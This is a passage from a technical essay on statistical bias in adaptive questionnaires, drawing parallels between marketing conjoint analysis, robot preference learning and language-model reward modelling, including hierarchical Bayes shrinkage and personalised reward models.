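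Hauser and Toubia find it reassuring that the bias is no larger than the response error, which was about 21% of total utility in this survey. They conclude that only close decisions would change. This comparison seems to understate the problem with ACA, because averaging over 80 people reduces random error in the mean by a factor of nine but does not reduce a bias that everyone's estimates share.

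### Pooling answers to different questions

Adaptive questions can cause a second bias even if nobody makes mistakes. Suppose half of all buyers have partworths of 2 for price and 1 for weight, and the other half have 1 for price and 2 for weight. The first answer correctly shows which feature each buyer cares about less. The program then asks about that feature, and every buyer answers 1.

Fitting each buyer separately recovers the right partworths, which average 1.5 for both features. Pooling all the answers in one regression gives 1 for both, because the first answers cancel out and the second answers come only from buyers who care little about the feature in question. Hauser and Toubia call this selection bias. They show that if the two partworths vary independently and uniformly within δ of the same average, the answers to the second question will average δ/3 too low.

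In a simulation with ten features and varied respondents, the pooled estimates were 41% too low on average. The smallest partworth was 60% too low, and the largest was 37% too low. This bias did not change with new response errors, but it disappeared when Hauser and Toubia put the same questions to new simulated respondents. The winner's curse instead disappeared with new errors and remained with new respondents, so the two biases are separate.

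They also work in opposite directions, as the laptop-bag survey shows. Pooling the answers of the 80 people in the ACA group gave partworths 53% lower than those from pooled answers to fixed questions. Fitting the same ACA answers one person at a time gave estimates far above those from the fixed survey.

### Plain choices

Both biases appeared in simulations of metric questions. Hauser and Toubia also tested the polyhedral method for plain choices, with 200 simulated respondents who each answered 16 questions about four products. They sorted the partworths by size and compared the errors with those from a fixed design. The errors did not differ significantly in any size category, and the adaptive questions were 3% more efficient.

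The result is encouraging, but it covers only one level each of accuracy and variety in people's tastes. The partworths were also normalised, so the test was not designed to detect a bias that inflates all of them by the same proportion. Such a bias would make people seem more consistent than they are without changing the ranking of products. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020) note in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts* that developers of polyhedral methods had themselves warned of endogeneity bias, and that one group had found it shrank as people answered more questions.

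Transport researchers noticed the problem before marketing researchers did. According to Danaf and colleagues, Bradley and Daly concluded in 1993 that adaptive surveys could give biased results when tastes vary. One of their remedies was to adapt the questions to information known about each person before the survey, since that information can't depend on errors in the answers.

### The reply from the likelihood principle

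Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, replied that a researcher who has the data can ignore how the program selected the questions. They relied on the likelihood principle, which holds that all the information the data contain about the unknown weights is in the likelihood function, the probability of the data for each possible value of the weights.

Danaf and colleagues set out the argument for choices. Write q for a question, a for an answer and w for the person's weights. The probability of a whole interview is

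P(a₁ | q₁, w) × Q(q₂ | q₁, a₁) × P(a₂ | q₂, w) × Q(q₃ | q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂) × …

Each Q is the probability that the program asks a particular question after the earlier ones. For a program like ACA, Q is 1 for the question the program picks. The weights affect Q only through the earlier answers, which are in the data. Given those answers, Q is a constant and doesn't change which weights fit best, so the researcher can analyse the answers as if the questions had been fixed in advance.

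In the two-laptop example, a Bayesian who follows the likelihood principle surprisingly reports the same estimates as before. Suppose a buyer answers 3 to the first question and 1 to the question about weight. The partworth for weight is then 1, and the partworth for price is 2 if the error was +2 or 6 if it was −2. Under a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible before the interview, these two possibilities are equally likely, so the estimate for price is their average, 4. If the buyer instead answers −1 and then 2, the partworth for price is 2 and the partworth for weight is 1 or 5, which averages 3. Over many interviews with this buyer, the estimates still average 3 for price and 2 for weight.

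The two sides agree about the numbers but disagree about what counts as bias. Hauser and Toubia fix the buyer and imagine repeating the interview, while Liu and colleagues fix the answers and consider all the buyers who might have given them. If buyers with partworths of 6 and 1 are as common as buyers with 2 and 1, then people who answer 3 and then 1 are split evenly between the two kinds, and 4 is the correct average for their first partworth, even though it is too low for the buyers with 6 and too high for those with 2.

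Avoiding bias now depends on the prior instead of the fixed design. If buyers with partworths of 2 and 1 are three times as common as buyers with 6 and 1, the correct estimate of the first partworth after those answers is 3. If the maker knows that no partworth exceeds 4, the only remaining possibility in both cases is 2 and 1, and the bias is gone. Bayesian estimates are right on average across buyers if the prior matches the real population. A flat prior is a poor match because it makes a partworth of 600 as likely as a partworth of 2. Hierarchical Bayes is designed to learn a better prior from the other respondents' answers.

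Liu and colleagues seem right that a complete likelihood needs no correction for selection. Hauser and Toubia's warning still applies to anyone who averages individual estimates made without a good prior, as a marketer might with ordinary regressions.

### Leaving out the first answers

The likelihood argument holds only if the estimation includes every answer that influenced a later question. ACA first asks people to rate how important each feature is, then uses these ratings to choose the first pairs. Hauser and Toubia left the ratings out of the estimation in their simulation with partworths from 10 to 100. Danaf and colleagues cite this omission as an example of how estimates become inconsistent. The omission can't fully explain the bias, because the two-laptop example uses every answer, and the first three of the four tests used ACA's own estimation method, which includes the ratings.

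Danaf and colleagues measured the effect of leaving answers out. They simulated 10,000 people who each saw 16 menus of three monthly travel plans and could choose one plan or none from each menu. The plans combined public transport, bike sharing and a number of taxi-style trips. The first two menus were random. For each later menu, the program estimated the person's tastes from all their earlier choices and showed the three plans it predicted they would like most.

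| Choices used in the estimation | Average value of public transport (true value 1.00) | Variance of the general taste for buying a plan (true value 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Menus 1 to 3 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| Menus 1 to 16 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Menu 3 only | 1.91 | 50.96 |
| Menus 3 and 4 | 1.33 | 7.60 |
| Menus 3 to 16 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

No estimate differed significantly from the truth when the data included all the menus. Leaving out the first two made the estimates badly wrong at first, because the third menu contained plans that suited each person and the data no longer showed why. The errors shrank as more menus were added, since later menus depended mostly on choices that were still in the data. Some error remained after 14 menus, when the estimated average taste for buying a plan was −0.42 instead of −0.50, a gap of about four standard errors.

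A researcher can break the condition without noticing. If an adaptive survey alternates between urban and suburban trips and the researcher fits a separate model to each kind, each model leaves out half of the answers that shaped the questions. The same happens if a screening question decides which options people see and the researcher then discards it. A recommender system with millions of users may also have too much history to use in full. *A control-function correction for endogeneity in random coefficients models* (Danaf, Guevara and Ben-Akiva, 2023) addresses that case.

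### When the model of the person is wrong

If a designer's model has the wrong shape, its estimates can depend on which questions the program asks, even when the designer keeps all the answers. Suppose the utility of x extra hours of battery life is √x, but the designer fits a straight line. Comparing 0 with 1 extra hour gives a utility of 1 per hour. Comparing 4 with 9 extra hours gives only 0.2 per hour, because utility rises from 2 to 3 over five hours. Two buyers with identical tastes who are asked different questions could therefore get weights that differ by a factor of five, even though their answers contain no errors and the likelihood includes all of them.

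Machine learning researchers knew of this weakness early on. David MacKay's 1992 paper *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* derived rules for choosing the most informative data. Its abstract warns that the rules assume a correct set of hypotheses, and that this may be their main weakness. MacKay also noted that selective sampling could cause bias, but dismissed the concern by citing the likelihood principle, 15 years before Liu and colleagues used the same principle in marketing.

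Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, question this dismissal, noting that the likelihood principle is controversial and that the argument assumes a correct model. Their concern differs slightly from Hauser and Toubia's. A model normally learns by minimising its average loss on the training data, which stands in for its average loss on all the data it will process. If a program selects unusual or difficult examples for labelling, the average loss on those examples is a biased estimate of the overall average, so training minimises the wrong quantity.

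They correct this by weighting each example according to how likely the program was to pick it. Suppose the program labels M examples from a pool of N. If it picked the m-th example with probability q, the loss on that example gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1]

When a program picks 100 examples from a pool of 1,000, the first gets a weight of 1 if the program was as likely to pick it as a random draw would have been, 0.19 if it was ten times as likely, and 1.90 if it was half as likely. The method requires every unlabelled example to have some chance of selection, so a program that always takes the top-scoring question has to add some randomness, for instance by picking uniformly at random a small share of the time.

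In the battery example, suppose that both comparisons are equally common in the pool but the program asks about 0 and 1 hours nine times out of ten. If people state their preferences as numbers, an ordinary least-squares fit gives 0.41 per hour. Weighting the answers to undo the imbalance gives 0.23, the same as a fit to the whole pool. That is still wrong for both comparisons, but it is the best straight line for the pool's mix of questions, and it no longer depends on how often the program asks each one.

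However, the weights do not solve Hauser and Toubia's problem. In the two-laptop example there are two answers and two unknown partworths, so estimates of 4 and 1 fit the first pair of answers perfectly, and changing the weight on either answer does not change them. The weights address the problem of a model that can't fit all the data, but Hauser and Toubia's bias occurs even when the model is exactly right.

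In experiments, the weights helped linear regression come close to the best possible fit with fewer labels. With neural networks of about 80,000 parameters that classified images, the weights removed the bias in the estimated loss but did not improve the trained networks, and often made them slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues explain this by overfitting. A flexible network does better on its training data than on new data, so its training loss underestimates its loss on new data. Selecting hard examples biases the estimate upward, so the two errors partly cancel. Of the 15 most-cited papers that built on a well-known method for active learning with images, they found that only two mentioned the bias and neither corrected it.

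### Robots that keep every answer

Programs that use volume removal or information gain meet Liu and colleagues' condition because they update a probability distribution over the weights with every answer. The robotics researchers did this because it is how Bayesian updating works, not in response to the debate about endogeneity. The programs need no further correction for this bias as long as the prior and the model of the person are right.

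Both are doubtful in practice. Bıyık and Sadigh cap the length of the weight vector at 1, but the weights of a robot's owners may not be spread evenly below that cap. Their faster version of volume removal also replaces the logit formula with an approximation in which the probabilities of the two answers sum to more than 1, unless one answer is practically certain. A candidate that predicts a tie gives each answer a probability of 1 instead of 0.5. This favours candidates that score the two options similarly, by up to a factor of two per question. The size of the distortion depends on the questions, and therefore on the earlier answers.

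A linear combination of seven driving features is also likely to misrepresent drivers' preferences. Most drivers care more about whether the next car is one metre away or two than whether it is 20 metres away or 21. A program that concentrates on choices between nearly equal options will estimate the slope in one region, and a planner may then use that estimate in another.

Hauser and Toubia's fourth test would be easy to repeat in a robot simulation. The researcher would keep the questions from an adaptive interview, draw fresh answers from the same simulated person and compare the weights estimated from the original and fresh answers. Studies that report only how quickly the estimates approach the true weights do not separate this bias from ordinary noise.

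Selection bias would return if each household robot adapted its questions to its own owner and a company fit one reward model to all the owners' answers. The pooled regression that came out 41% too low had the same structure. The company could avoid the bias by using a model that allows owners to differ, or by asking all owners some of the same questions.

### Language models and filtered labels

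Developers of language models usually adapt their questions between batches, using answers from the whole workforce of labelers, which greatly weakens the winner's curse. If 100 buyers with the same tastes answered the first laptop question, the standard deviation of the error in their average answer would be 0.2 instead of 2. The next question would change only if that error were below −1, which would practically never happen, so the bias would be close to zero. Hauser and Toubia likewise see no endogeneity problem in designs that adapt between groups of people rather than within one person's interview.

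A reward model with thousands of features has much less evidence about each one, though, so its predicted gaps remain noisy even after many labels. A rule that picks pairs with small predicted gaps from a large pool will still tend to pick pairs whose gaps the model has underestimated. This applies to Zhao and Jun's method, which favours pairs whose winner is still uncertain. The consequences are mild there, because inflating a gap does not change its sign. They are more serious when the size of the gaps matters, as it does in reinforcement learning.

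Dropping data is probably the greater risk. Developers may discard early batches of labels because the responses came from an outdated model, even though those labels trained the reward model that selected the later pairs. The likelihood of the remaining labels is then incomplete, as it was when Danaf and colleagues left out the first two menus. The bias should be smaller than in their simulation, where each person's menus depended on that person's own choices, but keeping the old labels would avoid it.

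Filtering on the labels themselves is worse. Suppose a developer treats disagreement with the current reward model as noise and deletes half of the labels that contradict it. If the reward model scores the better response higher, the deletion doubles the odds for that response in the remaining labels, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the reward gap under the logit model. A true gap of 1 becomes 1.69, and a true gap of 0.1 becomes 0.79. As in the two-laptop example, the absolute error is the same for both, but the proportional error is much larger for the small gap. If the reward model scores the worse response higher, the filter can make the mistake permanent. For example, a true gap of 0.5 in favour of one response becomes a gap of 0.19 in favour of the other.

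*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs after they are labelled, keeping those with small implied reward gaps. In a correct model, such a filter is harmless if it depends only on the two texts and on labels that stay in the training set, but not if a pair's own label helps decide whether the pair stays.

It is unclear whether Farquhar and colleagues' weights would help in training reward models. The weights did little good for the neural networks in the image experiments, but those networks were far smaller than reward models and learned a different task. The case for the weights is stronger in evaluation, where overfitting is not an issue. A reward model tested on pairs that a program selected for difficulty will look less accurate than it is on ordinary pairs, and the weights correct for that.

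Machine learning as a whole *reinvented* parts of this lesson and had one part first, since MacKay used the likelihood principle in 1992. *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* cites Berger and Wolpert's 1984 monograph on the principle but not MacKay, and Farquhar and colleagues do not cite Hauser and Toubia. Reward-learning researchers have at best *partly learned* the lesson. Those in robotics apply the remedy of keeping every answer but do not state the conditions under which it works. Language-model developers who filter their labels give up that remedy. Researchers in both areas appear to have *missed* the finding that small weights are inflated most, even in a correct model.

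## Pooling answers from people who differ

Suppose 200 laptop buyers have each answered ten choice questions. The laptop maker could fit one set of partworths to all 2,000 answers, but this would hide any differences between buyers. It could fit a separate set for each buyer, but each set would then rest on only ten answers. Hierarchical Bayes instead estimates a separate set for each buyer while also drawing on the other buyers' answers.

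Fitting a separate model to each person tends to overfit. Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser explain that if a person answers few questions relative to the number of partworths, small changes in the answers can greatly change the estimates from an ordinary regression. The problem can be even worse when the answers are plain choices. If a buyer picks the lighter of two otherwise identical laptops all five times, the maximum-likelihood partworth for lightness is infinite, because raising it always makes those five answers more likely.

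### How shrinkage works

The hierarchical logit model has two levels:

P(person i chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−wᵢ · z))

wᵢ ~ N(μ, Σ)

The first line is the usual logit formula, with separate weights wᵢ for each person and z for the feature difference. The second line assumes these weights come from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. A program usually estimates wᵢ, μ and Σ by simulation. In each round, it draws plausible weights for each person, given that person's answers and the current μ and Σ, and then draws a new μ and Σ, given everybody's current weights. After many rounds, the draws show which values are plausible for each person and for the population.

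The effect is to pull each person's estimate towards the population mean, which statisticians call shrinkage. For a single weight, it works approximately like this:

combined estimate = (1 − B) × own estimate + B × population mean

B = error variance / (error variance + population variance)

Suppose a buyer's own answers give a partworth of 2.0 for lightness, with an error variance of 1.0, and the population's partworths have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Then B is 1.0/1.25 = 0.8, and the combined estimate is 0.2 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. With this population, the buyer who picked the lighter laptop five times out of five has a most likely partworth of 0.87 instead of infinity.

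The table shows what happens if the first buyer answers more questions and the estimate from those answers stays at 2.0.

| Number of answers | Error variance of own estimate | Weight on own estimate | Combined estimate | Average squared error of combined estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Four times as many | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.125 |
| 16 times as many | 0.06 | 0.8 | 1.70 | 0.05 |

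The last column is an average over buyers in this population. If the maker ignored individual answers and used the population mean for every buyer, the average squared error would be 0.25. In the first row, combining the two sources is five times better than relying on a buyer's own answers, but only slightly better than using the mean alone.

With several weights, Σ also lets answers about one feature improve the estimate for another. Suppose the partworths for battery life and lightness have the same mean and variance, and a correlation of 0.8. If the estimate for a buyer's lightness partworth rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the estimate for battery life rises from 0.5 to 0.74, even if the buyer has answered no questions about batteries.

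Shrinkage can make estimates less accurate for unusual people. If the buyer's true partworth is 2.0, three standard deviations above the mean, the combined estimate has an expected squared error of 1.48, compared with 1.00 for the buyer's own estimate. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, also warn that shrinkage can distort estimates for atypical consumers when each person has made few choices.

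The normal distribution may also be wrong for the whole population. Suppose half of all buyers have a partworth of 0 for lightness and the other half have 2. For a buyer whose own estimate is 2.0 with an error variance of 1.0, a normal prior with the right mean and variance gives 1.5, while a prior with the right two groups gives 1.76. In the 1990s, DeSarbo, Ramaswamy and Cohen estimated such groups, called market segments, together with each segment's partworths from people's choices. *Modeling Multimodal Continuous Heterogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Chen et al., 2017) allows for several segments with variation inside each one.

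### Shorter questionnaires

Hierarchical Bayes allowed market researchers to ask each person fewer questions than there were partworths to estimate. Lenk, DeSarbo, Green and Young (1996), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, tested this on a survey in which people had evaluated complete product profiles. They deleted answers at random and re-estimated the partworths from the rest. The method still recovered individual partworths, and the variation between people, when each person had too few answers for a least squares estimate. Their model also gave each person a separate error variance, since people use rating scales differently, and could include known characteristics of each person.

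They then worked out mathematically how to divide a budget between recruiting more people and asking each person more questions. If everyone sees the same profiles, the best design uses more people and fewer profiles per person when tastes vary a lot relative to response error. A simplified version with one weight shows why. Let V be the variance of the weight across people, s² the error variance of one answer, and k the cost of recruiting a person, measured in answers. The number of answers per person that estimates the population mean most precisely is

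√(k s² / V)

If s² is 4, V is 0.25 and recruiting someone costs as much as four answers, the best number of answers per person is eight. If V is 1, it falls to four. Extra answers from the same person reduce response error, but the researcher cannot learn from them how other people's tastes differ.

Lenk and colleagues assumed that people answer equally well however long the questionnaire is. Most of the research they cite suggests that people get careless in long questionnaires, which would strengthen the case for short ones.

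### What one reward model does to disagreement

Suppose 30% of people prefer response A to response B by 4 units of utility, and 70% prefer B by 1 unit. Mean utility favours A, since 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. But the logit formula gives a 98.2% chance of choosing A in the first group and a 26.9% chance in the second, so the overall share of choices for A is

0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.483

A reward model with one score per response fits this share by scoring B 0.07 higher than A. This ranking is the reverse of their order by mean utility, and the scores make the responses look almost equal even though nobody is indifferent between them. More labels would only make the estimate of 0.07 more precise.

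This doesn't make A the better response, because adding up utilities assumes that a unit means the same thing for everyone, and choices can't confirm this. In any logit model, larger weights mean more consistent answers, so the first group may care four times as much as the second, or may care the same amount and answer four times as consistently. In the second case, we should count every gap as 1, and the mean becomes 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, which favours B. A developer who lets people differ still has to decide how to compare them, for example by maximising mean utility on some common scale, following the majority, or minimising the largest loss to any group. A developer who uses a single reward model adopts a rule implicitly.

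Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell identified that rule in 2023 while studying hidden context in preference data, meaning anything that affects the labels but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator was. They showed that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, the average chance that a response beats the alternatives, so the ranking depends on which alternatives are in the data. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. If the data contain only A and B, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model puts it first. If the data contain equal numbers of all three pairs, A still wins 60% of its comparisons but B wins 70%, so the reward model puts B first.

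Replacing the logit curve doesn't solve this problem. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) uses a method from econometrics to train language models without knowing how reward differences translate into choice probabilities. The method still assumes one average reward for each response and treats individual differences as random noise around it. If swapping the order of A and B doesn't affect people's choices, the unknown curve has to pass through 50% when the rewards are equal, so a response that people choose 48% of the time still ranks second.

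### Earlier reward models for many people

Machine-learning researchers started to share information across people well before RLHF became popular. In 2012, Houlsby, Huszár, Ghahramani and Hernández-Lobato proposed collaborative Gaussian processes, which describe person u's utility function as

f_u(x) = Σ_d w_{u,d} h_d(x)

Everyone shares the functions h_d, and each person has different weights on them. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which similar options tend to get similar values. Its kernel k(a, c) says how strongly the values of options a and c vary together. For comparisons, the researchers used the kernel for utility differences:

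k(a, c) + k(b, d) − k(a, d) − k(b, c)

This is the covariance between the utility differences in the pairs (a, b) and (c, d). It turns learning from comparisons into ordinary binary classification, with each pair as one example. They also chose questions by information gain, which *Asking Easy Questions* brought to robot preference learning seven years later.

Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a different approach for data without annotator identifiers. Their distributional reward models predict a range of utilities for each response. In the version with normal distributions,

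P(A over B) = Φ( (m_A − m_B) / √(v_A + v_B) )

where m and v are the means and variances of the two responses' utilities and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A high variance pulls all of a response's comparisons towards 50%, so the model can detect that a response is divisive from its results against many others. A developer can then train the language model to avoid responses whose utility might be very low. But this version would not put A first in the example with the 48% share, because any probability below 50% implies a lower mean. It also cannot tell an individual user which response that person would like.

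Poddar and colleagues tackled that in 2024 with variational preference learning, or VPL. A neural network called an encoder converts a user's comparisons into a normal distribution over a short list of numbers z. The reward model receives both the response and z. Training maximises

E[ln P(answers | z)] − KL( q(z | answers) ‖ p(z) )

Here q is the encoder's distribution for the user and p is the prior. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises q for moving away from p, which has a similar effect to shrinkage. The method can also use the uncertainty in z to choose informative questions for a user. The reward model may stop using z during training, a problem known as posterior collapse, and everybody then gets the same rewards. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*,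 attribute this to sparse feedback and to inferring each user's preferences in isolation.

Other methods resemble market segmentation. In 2024, MaxMin-RLHF fitted a reward model to each group it found in the data, then trained the language model to help the worst-off group. PAL represents a user's ideal response as a mixture of shared prototypes and scores responses by how close they are to that ideal.

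### Low-rank reward models

A reward model with 4,000 features in its last layer would need 4,000 weights per user. Most recent methods avoid this by learning a small number K of shared reward functions and giving each user K weights. One of these functions might reward brevity and another a formal tone. LoRe, which Bose and colleagues published in 2025, writes the reward as

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

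where e(x, y) is the list of features that a frozen network computes for prompt x and response y, V holds the K shared directions, and w_u holds the user's weights. With K = 8, the program estimates eight numbers for each new user. *An Affine-Subspace Shrinkage Approach to Choice-Based Conjoint Estimation* does something similar in marketing. It shrinks people's partworths towards a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that it chooses as part of the estimation.

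LoRe requires each user's weights to be positive and add up to 1. With one shared direction, every user therefore has the same reward function. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, remove the restriction and split the weights into two parts:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Everyone shares the average w̄, and δ_u is the user's departure from it. Training penalises large departures. This is close to the hierarchical Bayes used in marketing. As Liu and Zhang note, Evgeniou and colleagues showed in 2007 that the hierarchical Bayes estimate matches a penalised regression that pulls each person towards the population mean. Eldagla and colleagues, however, choose the strength of the penalty using validation data instead of estimating a covariance matrix for the population.

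The first test of the method used 60 simulated users with known and often opposite tastes. On one split of the data, a single direction for everybody predicted 52% of held-out choices, and directions fitted to individual users predicted 91%. With one shared direction and a positive or negative weight for each user, the method reached 89%, while LoRe performed at chance.

On real data, the individual terms did not measurably improve accuracy. The test used data from Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 15,000 people in five countries, and covered 200 English-language users with a median of 225 comparisons each. A standard reward model predicted 64% of held-out choices. The new method reached about 67%, but setting every δ_u to zero changed its accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, well within the noise. Removing the penalty on δ_u didn't help, and neither did keeping only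 the users with at least 250 comparisons. For new users, adapting the weights never beat using the population average, and with five comparisons it was 1.2 points worse.

LoRe fell to about 61%, below the standard reward model. It fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons, which suggests it had largely memorised them. Its developers had published better results, but told Eldagla and colleagues that a preprocessing bug had affected those numbers.

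### Learning the population's tastes

Lee and colleagues get more encouraging results from variational reward factorization (VRF). They object that methods such as LoRe estimate each user's weights separately and don't indicate how uncertain those weights are. VRF represents each user by a normal distribution, and the population by a mixture of K normal distributions learned from everyone's data. Each of the K shared reward functions corresponds to one distribution in the mixture.

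For a new user, VRF works as follows:

1. An encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a normal distribution.
2. The program averages their means, giving more weight to those with smaller variances. Two comparisons with means of 2.0 and 0.5 and variances of 1.0 and 0.25 average to 0.8. This is the same arithmetic as in shrinkage, but it combines a user's answers with one another and not with a population mean.
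3. It measures the distance from the result to each of the K distributions, counting differences in both location and spread, and gives closer ones more weight in the user's reward.

The population affects the estimate through the shared distributions in the third step and through a training penalty that keeps users close to the learned mixture.

VRF also makes more cautious predictions when the shared reward functions disagree. Suppose a user's weight is split evenly between one function that scores response A 4 points above response B and another that scores them equally. The average gap is 2, and the logit model predicts an 88% chance of choosing A. VRF divides the gap by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the gap across the functions, here 4. This lowers the prediction to 78%.

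Lee and colleagues compared several methods on three datasets. PersonalLLM has simulated users, who had very diverse tastes in this comparison. TL;DR contains the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected in 2020, limited to 150 training pairs per user. PRISM contains feedback on chatbot conversations, often about values, from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly, averaged over users it had trained on and new users.

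| Method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 90.4 | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.6 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 89.0 | 61.2 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 89.0 | 61.7 | 60.0 |
| VRF | 95.3 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

Three of the four personalised methods scored at most about one point above the single model on PRISM, and all three scored below it on the simulated users. VRF did best throughout, though its lead over the single model on real data was only about two points. PReF, another low-rank method from 2025, was right 94.4% of the time on PersonalLLM for users it had trained on, but only 81.1% for new users, compared with 90.5% for the single model.

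The learned population seems to matter. When Lee and colleagues replaced the mixture with a standard normal distribution, accuracy on PRISM fell from 61.8% to 60.2%, almost the same as the single model's. Removing other parts of VRF sometimes hurt performance just as much, so the prior does not explain all of the gain. VRF's probabilities were also much better calibrated on PRISM, with a typical gap between predicted and actual choice rates of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for the single model.

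Eldagla and colleagues also tested PRISM, and found that a user's own fitted direction predicted that user's choices no better than a randomly chosen user's direction. The two results may be compatible, because Lee and colleagues retrained the whole network, while Eldagla and colleagues used the same frozen features for every user, taken from a reward model trained on one set of preferences. Those features may have lost the information that distinguishes users. Eldagla and colleagues' method could detect an artificial preference added to the PRISM features, raising accuracy from 54% to 83%, but this does not test whether the features preserve real differences between users.

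Differences in training, rather than knowledge of the user, could also explain VRF's advantage over the single model. A simple check would be to give each user someone else's weights, a test that personalisation failed in Eldagla and colleagues' work. Until VRF passes it, its two-point advantage in accuracy is weak evidence that language models can learn individual tastes from a few comparisons.

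Another recent method, *One Adapts to Any* (2026), learns a starting point for new users. It trains initial weights so that a few steps of gradient descent on a new user's answers give a good reward model. This too behaves like shrinkage. In the laptop example, one step of size 0.2 from the population mean of 0.5 towards the buyer's own estimate of 2.0 ends at 0.8. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* also treats users as draws from an unknown population, but trains one network to infer a new user's reward from a few comparisons placed in its input, without further training.

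Marketing researchers are now trying the same idea. Liu and Zhang used TabPFN, a network trained in advance on large numbers of synthetic tables, to predict which yoghurt people would buy. It predicted purchases better than hierarchical Bayes and ran 16 times faster, provided that the table showed which purchases came from the same person. The advantage was largest for people with 10 to 40 purchases, where a normal prior can distort the estimates for atypical consumers. Further training on the population's choices helped for people with short histories. But the study covered only one product category, and TabPFN gives no mean, covariance matrix or posterior draws that a researcher can inspect.

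### A new user's first questions

A population distribution can also help choose the first question for a new respondent. Suppose almost all laptop buyers agree about price, with an average utility gap of 2 for a given price difference and a variance of 0.05. They disagree about screen size, with an average gap of 0 and a variance of 0.25. The earlier approximation for information gain gives about 0.04 bits for the question about screen size and about 0.004 bits for the question about price. A single reward model isn't enough for this comparison, because it estimates the averages but not the variances.

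The methods differ in how much of this information they keep.

| Method | Population distribution | Starting point for a new user | Chooses the user's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Bayes | Estimates mean and covariance | Population distribution | Can do so, using information gain |
| Collaborative Gaussian processes | Learns shared functions, with a prior on users' weights | The prior | Yes, by information gain |
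| Distributional reward models | A separate distribution for each response | No individual estimates | No |
| VPL | Implicit in the prior on z and the reward model | The prior | Yes |
| LoRe | None | Shared directions, but no learned weights | No |
| PReF | None | Shared directions, but no learned weights | Yes, where the weights are uncertain |
| VRF | Learns a mixture of normal distributions | The mixture | No |
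| Reward Basis Decomposition | Estimates the mean only | Population mean | No |
| *One Adapts to Any* | Learns initial weights only | Those weights | No |

LoRe and PReF come closest to starting from scratch with each user. Among the recent language-model methods, VRF estimates the population most explicitly, but it does not use that estimate to choose questions. Its tests could not have shown the benefit of doing so, because each dataset fixed which comparisons a user answered. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to recruit new people and give some of them questions chosen using the population distribution.

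The driving study used the same flat prior for everyone, which made sense because there were no earlier owners to learn from. A company that has already sold a thousand robots could use those owners' weights as the prior for the next owner. It should estimate the weights with a model that lets owners differ, to avoid selection bias.

The lesson is *partly learned*. Both fields took shrinkage from Bayesian statistics, and collaborative Gaussian processes combined it with active questioning in 2012. Several later language-model methods kept the individual weights but dropped the population distribution. Lee and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues have restored parts of it, though neither group discusses conjoint analysis in its related work.

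### Few answers and missing identifiers

A developer might object that RLHF projects don't have the data all this requires. An annotator may label only a few pairs, and the vendor may not say which annotator labelled which pair.

Having few answers per person makes it hard to estimate individual preferences, but is less of a problem for estimating those of the population. If 70% of people choose A over B, it may be that everyone chooses A 70% of the time, or that 70% always choose A and the rest always choose B. These cases look identical with one answer per person. If each person answers an equivalent question twice, their two answers will agree 58% of the time in the first case and 100% of the time in the second. Two answers each from a few hundred people would be enough to distinguish the cases, though not to learn much about any one person. A developer who expects few answers per annotator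 should therefore make sure that some of each annotator's questions overlap.

Some labelers also answer many questions. *One Adapts to Any* caps the TL;DR data at 100 or 150 training pairs per user to simulate limited feedback, which implies that some labelers had labeled more. PRISM is closer to what the objection describes, with an average of 5.7 conversations per user. For users with so few conversations, the best estimate may be the population mean, and a good hierarchical model will stay close to it.

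The missing identifiers are usually easier to fix. *One Adapts to Any* uses the annotator codes in the TL;DR data to tell users apart, so the information was available for one of the best-known pooled reward models. An arbitrary code is enough to show which answers came from the same person, and a developer can ask for one in the labelling contract. Linked answers about politics or religion can still reveal who somebody is, so the data still needs protection.

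If the codes are lost, a developer can use a distributional reward model to look for divisive responses. Known characteristics such as country or language can also explain some of the variation, as they do in Lenk and colleagues' model, but people in the same country differ too.

A harder problem is that annotators may not resemble the people who will use the system. Hierarchical Bayes estimates the distribution of tastes among the people who answered. If 30 contractors supplied the labels, their average taste is a poor prior for millions of users, and collecting more answers from the same contractors will not improve it.

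## Testing whether adaptive questions beat simpler ones

An adaptive program costs more to build and run than a fixed questionnaire, and it can lose its advantage if its model of the person is wrong. A designer has to try both on real people to find out whether the adaptive program is worth the trouble.

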